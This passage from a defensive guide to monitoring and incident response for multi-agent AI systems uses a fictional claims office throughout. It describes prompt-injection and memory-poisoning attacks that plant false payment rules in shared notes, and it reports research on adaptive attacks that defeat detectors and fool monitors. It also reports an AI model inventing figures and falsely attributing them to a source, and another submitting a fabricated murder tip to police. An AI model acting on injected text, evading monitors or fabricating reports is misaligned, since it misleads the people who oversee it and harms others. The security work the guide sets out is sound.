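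Adopting the conventions still makes sense, because a team that used its own field names would have to translate them for every new product. But the team should expect to add fields for memory writes and the limits on delegated authority, which Greptime's list of changes from 1.37 to 1.41 doesn't mention. It should also check that its software records prompts. OpenObserve, another vendor, notes that diagnosing a bad answer usually requires the actual prompt and response, but telemetry standards generally avoid capturing such sensitive content by default.

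### Building a provenance graph

A provenance graph shows which inputs, messages and stored items each later item or action depended on. The claims office can build one directly from its records. The input record adds a node for the PDF. The model call's record lists the PDF among its sources, so the software draws an arrow from the PDF to the summary. The memory write adds an arrow from the summary to note N-2093, and Friday's memory read adds an arrow from the note to the payments agent's prompt. The tool call adds the last arrow, from the prompt to the payment. An investigator can then follow the arrows in either direction.

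Li and colleagues' Agent-BOM generalizes this. (BOM stands for "bill of materials", a list of a product's components.) Its graph has one layer for lasting components, such as models, instructions, tools and long-term memory, and another for the details of each run, such as inputs, goals, context, decisions and actions. Edges within and between the layers record, for example, that an action invoked a tool or that one agent delegated to another. Nodes and edges carry security attributes, including the source of a text, how much to trust it, and whether a user confirmed the action.

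To build the graph, the software first collects the lasting components from code and configuration files. It then turns raw logs into nodes for each run. Recording code inside the agent framework captures steps that the logs miss, especially how each prompt was assembled. Finally, the software connects the nodes and adds the attributes.

Li and colleagues tried this on OpenClaw with GPT-5, in four attack scenarios. In one, an agent stored a deletion command disguised as a maintenance rule, then retrieved it in a later session and deleted its own workspace. The graph connected the original input to the deletion. This result is encouraging, but they staged every attack and report no figures for missed attacks, false alarms or the overhead of recording ordinary work. In the scenario with a planner and two other agents, the tampered message also had an invalid authentication status. But every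 message in the claims office attack is authentic, so the graph would have to rely on the recorded source of the text.

The graph can also contain too many arrows, because every text in a prompt gets one even if it didn't influence the agent's decision. If each run reads ten notes and writes one, a note may depend on ten others directly, up to 100 one step further back, and up to 1,000 a step beyond that. Retrieving fewer notes per run keeps the graph usable and makes it easier to test afterwards which item influenced the decision.

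### Protecting the records

Agent-BOM assumes that nobody can tamper with the recording system, which a team has to ensure in practice. The software around each agent should send events to a separate collector as they happen, and no agent's credentials should permit editing or deleting them. The agents' administrators shouldn't control the log store either, since an adversary who took over one of their accounts would then control both the agents and their logs.

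Including the previous event's hash in each new event makes later changes detectable, because altering one event breaks the match with the next. An adversary who controls the collector could recalculate the whole chain, so the team should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the collector can't change. Hashes don't reveal events that nobody recorded.

To find actions missing from the agents' records, the team needs the receiving system's own log. If the bank lists 2,000 payments for the day and the agents' records contain 1,999, one payment bypassed the recording. The bank's list works as a check because neither the agents nor their software wrote it. The mail server and the supplier register can provide the same kind of check.

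An agent's explanation of its own conduct is a claim that may be false. Mediafax describes an internal OpenAI model that failed to obtain revenue data, invented the figures and attributed them to the website it had been asked to use. An explanation may also be wrong because the model misjudged its situation. In its review of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

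Agent-BOM has nodes for an agent's reasoning. SC Media advises against requiring captured reasoning as evidence, because most production systems don't expose it, and where a system offers summaries, nobody has verified that they match the model's computation. It instead recommends a "decision trace" that records what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. A team can build most of the Agent-BOM graph from those observations and mark any stated reasoning as unverified.

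### Content, privacy and sampling

Some teams will prefer to store hashes instead of full prompts, because claim files contain details of injuries, addresses and bank accounts. Investigators can use a hash to prove that a surviving document is the one an agent read, but they can't recover a deleted document's text from it. They also can't search hashes for slightly reworded copies of an attack, because changing one character produces a completely different hash. Hashing gives short values little privacy, because a computer can quickly try every possibility, such as all 100 million eight-digit account numbers.

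It is better to keep the full text encrypted in a store that few people can open, and to put only its hash and location in the event. Passwords and keys should never reach that store. The recording software can replace them with labels such as "bank key 3", but a key that appears in a prompt also needs to be changed for a new one. If the office encrypts each claim's text with its own key, it can destroy that key when the law requires the text to be deleted, and keep the rest of the graph.

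Engineers often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to measure delays but can miss an attack. If the office kept a random 10% of its runs, it would have had a 90% chance of discarding the run in which the PDF planted the false rule. Keeping only runs with errors would be worse, because that run had no errors and would certainly have been discarded. The office should record every run and sample only to choose which runs people review.

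Recording every run in full is affordable at 20,000 runs a day. If each run makes 12 model calls with 40 kilobytes of text apiece, the records take up 9.6 gigabytes a day, or about 3.5 terabytes a year. At two or three US cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's text costs roughly $70 to $105 a month. Searching it and controlling access would cost more.

### How long to keep the records

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The website had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

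*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among unintended actions by Anthropic's models. No adversary was involved. The model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" (Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

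The delay still matters to a defender. With 30-day retention, the transcript would have disappeared on 17 August, six weeks before anyone looked for it. With 90-day retention, it would have survived, but with only nine days left when the police heard about it. Long retention made an explanation possible once somebody looked, although it didn't make Anthropic notice the tip any sooner.

Other delays were longer. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, an April incident at Anthropic went undetected for about three months, and the company began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The first review covered about 141,000 transcripts, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Another incident, from January, came to light only in August. The full search covered 481 million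 transcripts, according to the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A disclosure by one organisation can thus lead another to search months of its own records.

These few cases come from AI developers. Adversaries' attacks might take longer to discover if they are better hidden, or less time if stolen money prompts complaints. The known delays may also be misleadingly short, because a company can't discover an old incident in records it has deleted. For the claims office, keeping full text for a year and the shorter events for two years seems a reasonable start. The office should keep the record of a shared note's origin for as long as any agent can read the note, and for a year afterwards. Once the team suspects an incident, it should suspend deletion of all related records.

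### The existing SIEM and a separate store

The shorter events belong in the SIEM that the SOC already uses. It holds the sign-ins, staff identities and network records that analysts need to compare with the agents' actions, and the SOC's alert rules and on-call analysts already depend on it. SC Media warns that a parallel system for agents becomes "a second console nobody watches", and recommends buying only agent platforms that can export these events.

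The full text is better kept in a separate store, because many SIEM products charge by the volume they take in and most analysts don't need to read claimants' medical details. If each of the office's runs produces 40 events of one kilobyte, the SIEM receives 0.8 gigabytes a day instead of the full 9.6. A provenance graph may also need a database designed for following long chains of links. Yang and colleagues note that wider visibility improves detection but concentrates sensitive information in the monitoring system, which makes the text store worth attacking. The office should give the store separate credentials and log every time someone opens a record. An analyst who sees a suspicious payment in the SIEM can then, with permission, follow the event's link to the exact text.

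## Detecting manipulation

The SOC has a record of what every agent read and did, but nobody can read 20,000 runs a day, so detection software has to pick out the few that an analyst should review. The hypothetical claims office could use fixed rules about actions, baselines of normal behaviour, classifiers that look for injected instructions, detectors that compare the messages passing between agents, or canaries (planted items that no legitimate run should touch).

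### Fixed rules on consequential actions

A fixed rule applies to the action an agent attempts, whatever text prompted it. The checks on tool calls already refuse some actions, and each refusal can also raise an alert. If the bank tool refuses a payment because the account isn't in the supplier register, an analyst should still find out where the agent got the account number.

Other actions are permitted but risky enough to flag:

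- a payment to an account that changed in the past 30 days
- a letter that contains another customer's name or address
- a new shared note that contains a bank account number
- a payment that relied on a note from a different claimant's email

The last rule uses the source that the recording software attached to each note. It would flag the repair-shop theft at the first diverted payment. A broader rule that flagged any payment influenced by outside text would be useless, because almost every claim begins with a stranger's email.

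Rules cost little to run, and no wording in an email can stop them from raising an alert. But they miss harm that nobody anticipated and harm that stays within the limits, such as a fictitious £300 claim paid to the claimant's own account. Staff also have to keep the rules up to date, because a rule about repair shops won't cover car-hire firms if the office starts paying them too.

### Baselines of each agent's behaviour

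An agent's baseline might include how many notes it writes in an hour or which tools it calls and in what order. As with human users, departures from the baseline can reveal attacks that no rule covers. But Rittenhouse and Johnson, whose guidance Help Net Security summarises, warn that models of human behaviour don't carry over to agents. An AI coding tool that runs many processes at once looks suspicious to older detection software even when the tool is working as designed.

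The team also has to choose what to count. Before the office checked payments against the supplier register, the thief's false note diverted 12 payments a day. Suppose 40 payments on a normal day go to accounts the office first used within the past week. If that number varies at random, its standard deviation is about six, so a rise to 52 is less than two standard deviations and could easily be chance. The same 12 payments stand out clearly in a baseline for the repair shop alone, because all of its roughly 600 payments in the previous month went to a single account.

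Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules, starting with the riskiest agents. Help Net Security notes that those agents are already working while the data is collected. The claims office would process 600,000 runs in 30 days. If a thief planted the false note at the end of the first week and nothing else stopped it, the note would divert nearly 300 payments by the end of the month. The finished baseline would also treat the thief's account as normal.

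Several measures reduce this risk. The default-deny checks on tool calls don't need a baseline, so they work from the first day. Staff could release the payments during the first month, as in the phased start described earlier. The team could also compare the new data with clerks' payment records from before the office had agents, since an attack on the agents can't have contaminated those records.

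The 30-day figure is practitioners' advice, and the article cites no experiment to support it. A month of data may not include a winter storm, so the rush of claims after one would set off false alerts. A new model or new instructions can also change what is normal. If the office rewrites the planner's instructions every three weeks, it will never have 30 days of data on one version. Baselines for facts that don't depend on the version, such as which account a shop uses, last longer.

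### Classifiers that read content

A content classifier is often a small language model trained on harmless text and known injections. It scores each new text, and other software holds or flags anything above a threshold. The claims office could run one on incoming mail, on notes before they enter shared memory and on messages between agents. The classifier must receive the same text as the agent, because if it reads only the visible page of a PDF, it will miss instructions hidden from human readers.

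A classifier can stop an attack before any agent acts on it, and it may recognise new wording that a list of suspicious phrases would miss. It is weaker against a false statement that contains no obvious command. For example, "Please note our new bank details" appears in both genuine and fraudulent invoices, and the sentence doesn't show who owns the account.

The main drawback is delay to honest customers. If each run starts with one email and the classifier wrongly holds 1% of those emails, about 200 claimants a day wait for a person to release their mail. Raising the threshold reduces that number but lets more hostile text through.

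### Detectors that use the communication graph

A detector can also examine how messages pass through the whole group of agents. For example, *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

1. At the end of each round of discussion, the software turns each agent's outputs so far into an embedding.
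2. It draws a graph with one point for each agent and an arrow for each link between agents. Each arrow carries an embedding of the messages sent along it.
3. A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers using the numbers of the agents that sent it messages and the messages themselves. Repeating this step brings in information from agents further away.
4. A classifier converts each agent's final numbers into a probability that the agent is under attack.
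5. The software removes the outgoing links of every agent it flags, so the others don't receive that agent's messages in the next round.

The network learns from labelled examples that the researchers generated with groups of GPT-4o-mini agents, telling some agents to mislead the rest.

The detector was tested on groups of agents arranged as chains, trees, stars and random networks, using five models. In some tests, attacking agents pushed wrong answers to quiz questions. Other tests used hidden instructions to make agents misuse a tool, or placed false content in an agent's memory. The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave a wrong answer, so it includes ordinary mistakes. For a star of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions, the rate was 25% before any discussion. After three rounds of discussion, it was 74% without the detector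 and 29% with it.

The results for tool misuse differed between models. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents, the detector cut the misuse rate from 37% to 3%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate was higher with the detector in all four layouts, for example 29% instead of 21% in a chain. A SOC would therefore have to test such a detector on its own agents and retest it whenever it changed models.

The detector worked on larger groups without retraining. Trained on groups of eight agents, it reduced the rate in a group of 65 from 51% to 12%. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents have already been manipulated by the time the detector identifies an attacker. That may be acceptable when agents are debating a quiz question, but detection comes too late if the first manipulated output is a payment.

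The graph's arrows represent messages, so it wouldn't show a false payment rule spreading through the claims office's shared memory. The office would have to take the links between runs from its provenance graph and add them to this one, which these experiments didn't test.

### Learning from normal runs only

A SOC is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled attacks on its own agents. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detector on normal runs alone. For each agent, the detector combines the embedding of its output with those of its neighbours and the average for the whole group. During training, random noise is added to some of the normal embeddings, and the detector learns to distinguish these from the rest. In use, an agent's suspicion score rises as its representation becomes less like those of the other agents. The system then cuts the links of the agents with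 the highest scores.

Miao and colleagues measured detection by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked agent above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 50%, and perfect ranking scores 100%. G-Safeguard scored 94% to 100% on the attacks for which it had training examples, while BlindGuard scored 60% to 94%. When they trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested both detectors on memory poisoning, BlindGuard did better, scoring 73% to 79% against G-Safeguard's 60% to 64%. BlindGuard's training on normal runs seems to help against an unfamiliar attack, although a score in the seventies still means many mistakes.

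The test also made detection easier because exactly three agents were under attack each time, and the software always flagged the three highest scorers. In a group with no agents under attack, the same setting would still flag three. Cutting three of the claims office's five agents out of every run would stop the office, so it would need a threshold that usually flags none. AUC doesn't show how many false alerts such a threshold would produce.

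Many of the test groups also discussed a single question, so an agent that disagreed with the others was a reasonable suspect. In the claims office, the mail reader summarises letters and the payments agent sends money, so their outputs should differ. Training on the office's own runs might teach the detector to expect this, but the published tests don't show whether it would.

Other researchers have tried to improve on these designs. *GUARDIAN* represents the group as a series of snapshots over time to follow how errors spread. Pan, Liu and colleagues argue in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that earlier graph detectors rely mainly on the meaning of whole sentences and are hard to interpret. Their alternative, XG-Guard, also examines individual words and shows which ones raised an agent's suspicion score. That would save an analyst time, because a score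 like "agent 4 is 87% suspicious" doesn't show where to look.

### Checking a message before delivery

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an incoming message would do to the group before any agent receives it, whereas G-Safeguard and BlindGuard wait for an agent to produce something suspicious. The software adds the message to the intended recipient's state in a simplified copy of the group, and a graph neural network estimates how the message's influence would spread. A second network, trained only on normal runs, then tries to reconstruct the resulting states. It reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that something is wrong.

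The threshold comes from the errors in normal runs:

threshold = *m* + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

Here *m* is the median error, and MAD is the median distance of the errors from *m*. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the errors are normally distributed. The software flags a message if the error for any agent, or for the group as a whole, exceeds its threshold. It blocks hostile messages from outside. If someone has altered a message between two agents, the software discards it and has the sender rewrite it, so the sender stays in the group.

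Shi and colleagues compared the detectors in groups of eight agents facing three attacks each, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. These are the average attack success rates over four layouts.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Tool misuse | 54.1% | 18.1% | 28.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Memory poisoning | 51.2% | 39.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
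| Altered messages | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 17.4% | 20.3% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

Most of SAIGuard's lead comes from memory poisoning. Without those attacks, its average is 6.0% and XG-Guard's is 9.0%. The test setup also helped SAIGuard, because when SAIGuard detected a malicious prompt to an agent, the software replaced the prompt with a harmless one. A real office would have no harmless version of an attacker's email to substitute, so it would have to block the email or send it to a person. The reported gain in completed tasks is therefore probably too optimistic.

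Against memory poisoning, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the hostile messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were hostile. If three in eight messages were hostile, as the setup suggests, it wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. That error rate looks excellent in an experiment with so many attacks.

False alerts may become more frequent as the number of agents grows. On a bell curve, about 0.13% of normal errors exceed a threshold three standard deviations above the average. With eight agents, there are nine errors to check, one for each agent and one for the group as a whole, so the chance of a false alert is about 1.2% if the errors are independent. With 80 agents, there are 81 errors to check and the chance is about 10%. Real errors won't be independent or follow a perfect bell curve. The paper's test with 80 agents measured successful attacks, so a large deployment would need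 to measure its false alerts separately.

### Canaries

Conventional security teams plant fake passwords and files that nobody has a reason to use, and investigate whenever somebody uses one. The claims office could create a file for a customer who doesn't exist and raise an alert if any agent opens it. It could also put an invented reference number in the file and search outgoing letters for that number.

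A canary works regardless of how the adversary persuaded the agents or how many of them took part. It is best at catching broad searches. Suppose the office plants 20 false files among 200,000, and the limits on the document retriever fail. An adversary who copies 10,000 files at random has a 64% chance of taking at least one canary (1 − 0.95²⁰). The canaries would almost certainly not detect the theft of a single named customer's file, and they would not detect the repair-shop theft.

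Canaries need more care with agents than with people. Agents retrieve notes by similarity, so a planted note that resembles real ones will sometimes turn up in a normal run. A note unlike the real ones avoids these false alarms, but an attacker's request is then less likely to retrieve it. If the planted item includes a bank account, the account should belong to the insurer in case an agent pays it by mistake. The list of canaries has to stay out of the agents' instructions, because a manipulated agent might reveal it. The graph detectors have experimental results to support them, but the case for canaries here rests only on this reasoning and conventional practice.

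### How many alerts are real

An alert's usefulness depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose 2 of the claims office's 20,000 daily runs are manipulated, and a detector flags 95% of manipulated runs (its sensitivity) and 1% of the others (its false-positive rate). The office can apply the detector to every run, or only to 1,000 runs that a rule selects for their especially consequential actions, such as large payments, payments to recently changed accounts and letters that enclose private documents.

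| | All 20,000 runs | 1,000 selected runs |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated runs | 2 | 2 |
| True alerts per day | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| False alerts per day | 200 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 16% |

At ten minutes per alert, checking the alerts takes almost 34 hours a day without the rule and two hours with it. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but the rule reduces the work by removing 19,000 harmless runs that could have produced false alerts.

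The calculation assumes that both attacks are among the selected runs. If the rule leaves one out, the office catches 0.95 attacks a day on average and only 9% of its alerts are real. The rule can easily miss memory poisoning, because the run that stores a false note may neither pay anyone nor send a letter. It should therefore also select runs that store new notes about payments, even though that means more runs to check.

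It also assumes the same false-positive rate in both groups. Large or unusual payments may trigger a detector even when they are legitimate. If the rate among the selected runs is 5%, the office gets 50 false alerts a day and under 4% of all alerts are real. Detectors that check individual messages make the problem worse because each run contains many messages. With ten messages in a run and an independent 1% false-positive rate for each, nearly 10% of harmless runs would produce at least one false alert.

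The assumption of two attacks a day is the weakest, since nobody knows the real rate. If only two manipulated runs arrive in a month, the selected runs produce about 300 false alerts that month and fewer than two true ones. However, a successful attack may leave several related signs. If 12 diverted payments all relied on one note, the analyst should see one case with 12 pieces of evidence, which is much easier to notice than 12 separate alerts.

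Before relying on a detector, the office can measure the detector's false-positive rate on its own runs by operating it silently and having staff check a sample of what it flags. For half the alerts to be real when the detector checks all 20,000 daily runs, its false-positive rate would need to be about 1 in 10,000. Roughly 30,000 harmless runs without a false alert would support a rate that low with 95% confidence, and the office produces that many in a day and a half. Measuring sensitivity is harder because it requires attacks like those a real adversary would use.

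### Attackers who adapt to the detector

The main experiments on G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and SAIGuard used fixed attacks that were not adapted to how the detector worked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's own restrictions), and defeated all 12. Success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original studies had mostly reported rates near zero.

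Four of the 12 were classifiers that read content. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the attack texts that succeeded didn't look harmful, so a classifier could catch them only by flagging much more legitimate text. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

Two other defences relied on hidden signals, an idea related to canaries. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alert if the agent makes the same tool call again. Attacks that used no knowledge of how MELON worked beat it 76% of the time, and attacks that used full knowledge beat it 95% of the time. This shows that secrecy alone is poor protection. It doesn't show that planted customer files fail, because they work differently, raising an alert when an agent opens them.

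These attackers had a large computing budget and, in the automated tests of classifiers, learned the detector's score after each attempt. A thief may lack these advantages. The claims office shouldn't reveal such scores to people who send it mail, but hiding them may not be enough. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who received limited feedback. On a selected set of cases, the participants together beat every defence, while an automated attack had a 69% success rate.

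None of the 12 was a graph detector for groups of agents, so the robustness of graph detectors remains untested. There is little reason to expect them to do much better, since they also learn what hostile or unusual text looks like. In the claims office calculation, an attacker who reduced the detector's sensitivity from 95% to 10% would leave it with one true alert every five days among about 50 false ones. The analysts would see almost the same number of alerts and might not notice that the detector was missing most attacks.

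### Manipulated monitors and local blind spots

Nasr and colleagues found that models used to judge whether an output is harmful can also be fooled, which supports the warning in the October key practices about attacks on monitors. A manipulated monitor might let a hostile message through or wrongly flag an uncompromised agent. If its verdict automatically cut off the planner, the adversary could stop the whole office by manipulating only the monitor.

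To limit this damage, the office should give the monitor no tools and no access to shared memory. The monitor should return only a fixed verdict, such as "pass" or "review", with the ID of the suspicious message. It may add an alert but never cancel one raised by a fixed rule. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, as it does for the other agents.

A monitor attached to one agent can't compare that agent's messages with what happens elsewhere, so it can miss the true but selective reports described earlier. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that such a monitor will miss collusion and coordinated manipulation, and proposes separate monitoring agents that follow the whole conversation.

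A small experiment by Shi and colleagues appears to measure this gap. They attacked one of six agents through a tool and compared the group with an unattacked copy. No agent's state differed by more than 3%, but the combined state differed by 52%. A larger difference in the combined state is plausible, but its size depends on how the researchers combined the states. Placing the six states side by side could not produce a difference above 3%. The 52% is therefore a distance between two sets of numbers and is little evidence of how much harm the attack did.

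Yang and colleagues note that a local monitor may hold a detailed history of its neighbours, while a global monitor often covers more agents but with coarser logs. A central monitor that can also intervene does more damage if it fails. The claims office can keep local checks at each tool and send their results to a central detector, so that payment limits still apply if the central detector is lost.

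### The case for layered detection

Detectors may be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat them. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks and are a useful but limited part of a defence. Google's search of the public web found mostly crude injections, and the detectors in the comparison above substantially reduced the success of fixed attacks.

The thief in the claims office had a 10% chance of planting a false rule with each PDF, and so a 65% chance with ten. If a classifier stops 80% of the PDFs, the thief's chance falls to 2% with each PDF and 18% with ten. The thief would then have to send about 52 PDFs to get back to a 65% chance, and around 42 of those would raise alerts. Somebody who investigated the first few alerts would discover the attack.

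This advantage largely disappears if the thief can test wording privately, as anyone can by downloading a public classifier. If the thief finds wording that passes 90% of the time, ten PDFs have a 61% chance of success and would raise only one alert on average. Adding a similar classifier may not help much, because the same wording may pass both.

Layers that depend on different information are more promising. Wording that gets past a classifier doesn't add the thief's account to the supplier register or change the source that the recording software logged for a note. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated used prompts, training, filters or hidden signals, so that result doesn't apply to a payment rule that never reads the text. For payments, the office should rely on such rules and use the model-based detectors as extra warning. Private information in letters is harder to protect,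 because a rule can check the recipient but can't always recognise a sensitive detail. A content classifier on outgoing letters is worth its false alerts, even though a skilled attacker may get past it.

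## Triaging an incident, containing it and notifying others

One Monday afternoon, an analyst at the fictional claims office receives an alert. The planner has approved seven storm-damage claims without an inspection report in the past ten minutes, when it normally approves one or two such claims a day. The analyst doesn't know yet whether an adversary is involved, and about 14 more runs start every minute.

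### The first questions after an alert

The cause could be manipulation, a malfunction or an unusual but legitimate task. A malfunction would probably have started with a change, such as new instructions for the planner. The task would be legitimate if, for example, a manager had waived inspection reports after a bad storm. The analyst can check both possibilities in a few minutes by reading the version records and making a phone call.

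In this case nothing has changed and nobody has waived anything. The traces show that all seven runs read the same shared note, N-3127, an instruction to approve storm claims under £1,000 without an inspection report. The note's sources field lists an old letter from a claimant. The document retriever opened the letter that afternoon and saved its hidden instruction as if it were office policy, so manipulation is now the likely explanation.

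The analyst shouldn't wait for proof of the cause, because the approvals have to stop regardless. The cause matters more for later reporting, because prompt injection attacks fall outside the definition of "SI control incidents" in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

Next, the analyst needs to know what the false text could lead agents to do. The inventory shows that the planner can delegate to the payments agent, and claims this small don't need a person's approval. The text is also in shared memory, where any later run can read it, and runs that have read it may have saved its advice in their own notes. Harm is still growing, because storm claims make up 5% of the office's work. The office has paid two of the seven claims, and staff can still hold the other five.

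Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends also considering regulatory exposure and the blast radius during triage. The blast radius is everything a manipulated agent could reach or has already affected. N-3127, for example, has affected seven runs but could reach every storm claim. The analyst should decide what to contain based on everything it could reach, and whom to notify based on the runs it has already affected.

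### A severity scale

NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to set up severity scoring before an incident, but leave the scores themselves to future work, so a team has to write its own scale. The claims office could use the scale below.

| Level | What has happened | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hostile text arrived, but no agent acted on it | A classifier holds a PDF with hidden instructions | Search for the same text in other claims that day |
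| 2 | An agent acted on it, within one run, and staff can undo the effect | The mail reader enters a false repair date, and the planner rejects the claim | Hold the run and check the sender's other claims within an hour |
| 3 | The text reached shared memory or an agent that can pay or write to outsiders | Note N-3127 | Contain it within minutes and call the incident lead |
| 4 | Serious harm is permanent and growing, or the adversary can change the controls | Letters are disclosing customers' files, or someone has altered the supplier register | Stop the harmful actions at once, then call senior managers and lawyers |

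The scale grades an incident by what the text can reach as well as by the loss so far. N-3127 would look like a minor error if the office graded it only by the two payments already made. When the analyst can't tell whether text has reached shared memory, the incident should start at level 3, since the level is easy to lower later.

Level 1 events are worth recording even though nothing went wrong. A PDF that the classifier caught, for example, may be the fifth one its sender tried. NIST, NSA and CISA define a similar "near-miss" category for uninstructed actions and note that such events may reveal gaps in the controls.

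### Containment choices, from narrow to broad

Containment stops an attack from spreading or doing more harm. Removing the false note and recovering the money come later. The analyst can choose among several stop controls that the office built in advance.

| Choice | What it leaves open | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Block one tool, such as the bank connection | Wrong approvals pile up, and letters may still promise payment | Every customer's payment |
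| Revoke an agent's credentials | Other agents can still act on its earlier messages, and on tokens it passed on if tools don't check for revocation | All work that needs that agent, including half-finished tasks |
| Cut outgoing traffic | False notes still spread inside the office | Letters, payments and possibly the agents' connection to their model |
| Quarantine an agent, cutting it off but keeping it for investigation | Its notes stay in memory, where other agents can read them | The agent's whole share of the work |
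| Freeze memory, blocking reads and writes | Runs that have already read the false note continue | Any run that needs a genuine note |
| Stop the whole system | Completed payments and disclosures stand, and the false note is still there at restart | Everything |

If an outside company hosts the agents' model, a rule that blocks all outgoing connections also stops every agent from working. The office should test before an incident whether its network rules can block letters and payments without blocking model calls.

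For note N-3127, the analyst can choose a narrower containment measure than any in the table. The memory software can hide that one note, and the payment software can hold every payment from a run that read it. Honest storm claims then wait for a person to review them, while the other 95% of the office's work continues. According to ExecutiveGov, the NIST workshop report names "authorization-scoped containment" as an area that needs more attention. In the claims office, this could mean withdrawing the planner's authority to approve storm claims but still letting it handle windscreen claims.

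Narrow containment depends on knowing where the text went. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that failing to grasp an incident's scope could lead to suspending the whole system unnecessarily. An office without records of memory reads would not know the incident's full scope.

The guidance by Rittenhouse and Johnson, as reported by Help Net Security, calls for broader containment on four layers at once: revoking credentials and suspending sessions, blocking outgoing traffic, disabling tools and freezing the agent's state, and restricting data while increasing logging. This is sensible for a level 4 incident, or for one agent whose work a person can take over. Using it on the planner would stop nearly all claims because of a note that affects one in 20.

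Saul's slides recommend preparing a containment decision tree. The claims office's tree could have these branches:

- If money or private data is leaving, block the tool that sends it.
- If the text is in shared memory, hide the note and every note derived from it. If the analyst can't identify them all within five minutes, block all reads.
- If an agent keeps producing hostile output from clean inputs, quarantine it.
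- If the adversary can change permissions, the supplier register or the stop controls themselves, stop the system.

More than one branch may apply. N-3127 calls for the first two, with the payment block limited to runs that read the note.

### Why stopping the alerting agent often fails

The planner set off the alert, but its software and instructions are unchanged. The document retriever wrote the note, N-3127. If staff restart the planner, it will read the note again on the next storm claim. An analyst used to handling infected laptops might still isolate the planner because it set off the alert.

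Quarantining the retriever would stop it from writing more false notes, but N-3127 would remain. Hiding it may not be enough either. If the planner saved a summary after each of the seven approvals, and two of the summaries repeat the false rule, later runs can pick up the rule from those summaries. Nothing would link those runs to the original note unless the recording software kept the sources.

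The analyst has to trace the attack backward from a wrong approval to the note, the retriever and the letter. The analyst then has to trace it forward from the letter to every note, message and payment that depended on it, including those that didn't set off an alert. Containment has to cover everything found in the forward trace. The office uses the backward trace to identify which sender to watch and which entry point to close.

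### What to preserve before stopping anything

Some containment measures destroy evidence needed to trace an incident. Restarting an agent may erase its current prompt and any unfinished plan. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, including the state of the database used to find similar notes. Its containment measures for systems with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. A responder who took these measures before making copies would delete a false note in memory along with the record of how it was stored.

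The office should copy or preserve:

- the shared memory, including its search index
- each affected agent's current prompt, plan and unfinished tool calls
- messages and payments still in the queue
- active delegation tokens and the list of revoked ones
- the exact versions of models, instructions and tool descriptions
- the original letter, with its hidden text

The coalition's list also includes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An office that uses a hosted model can't copy the weights, so it should record the exact model version and ask the provider to keep its own logs.

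Copying everything before acting can be too slow. If a full copy of memory takes four minutes, nearly three more runs read the note in that time. The analyst can instead hold payments and hide the note immediately, since neither action erases anything, and then make the copies. Measures that erase something, such as a restart, should wait until the copies are made unless serious harm would continue in the meantime.

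### What each minute costs

The number of affected runs depends on how fast the office works, how many runs read the note and how long it stays available:

affected runs = runs per minute × share that read the note × minutes until containment

The office starts 13.9 runs a minute, and 5% of them read note N-3127. Detection takes 10 minutes. If staff then need 30 minutes to confirm the attack, find someone with the authority to act, and hide the note, about 28 runs are affected (13.9 × 0.05 × 40). If software hides the note one minute after detection, about 8 are affected.

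Automatic containment keeps about 20 runs from reading the note here, and that number would be the same if detection took much longer. If nobody had noticed the note for four days, about 4,000 runs would have read it, and acting 29 minutes faster would hardly have mattered. An office with slow detection should speed up detection before it automates containment.

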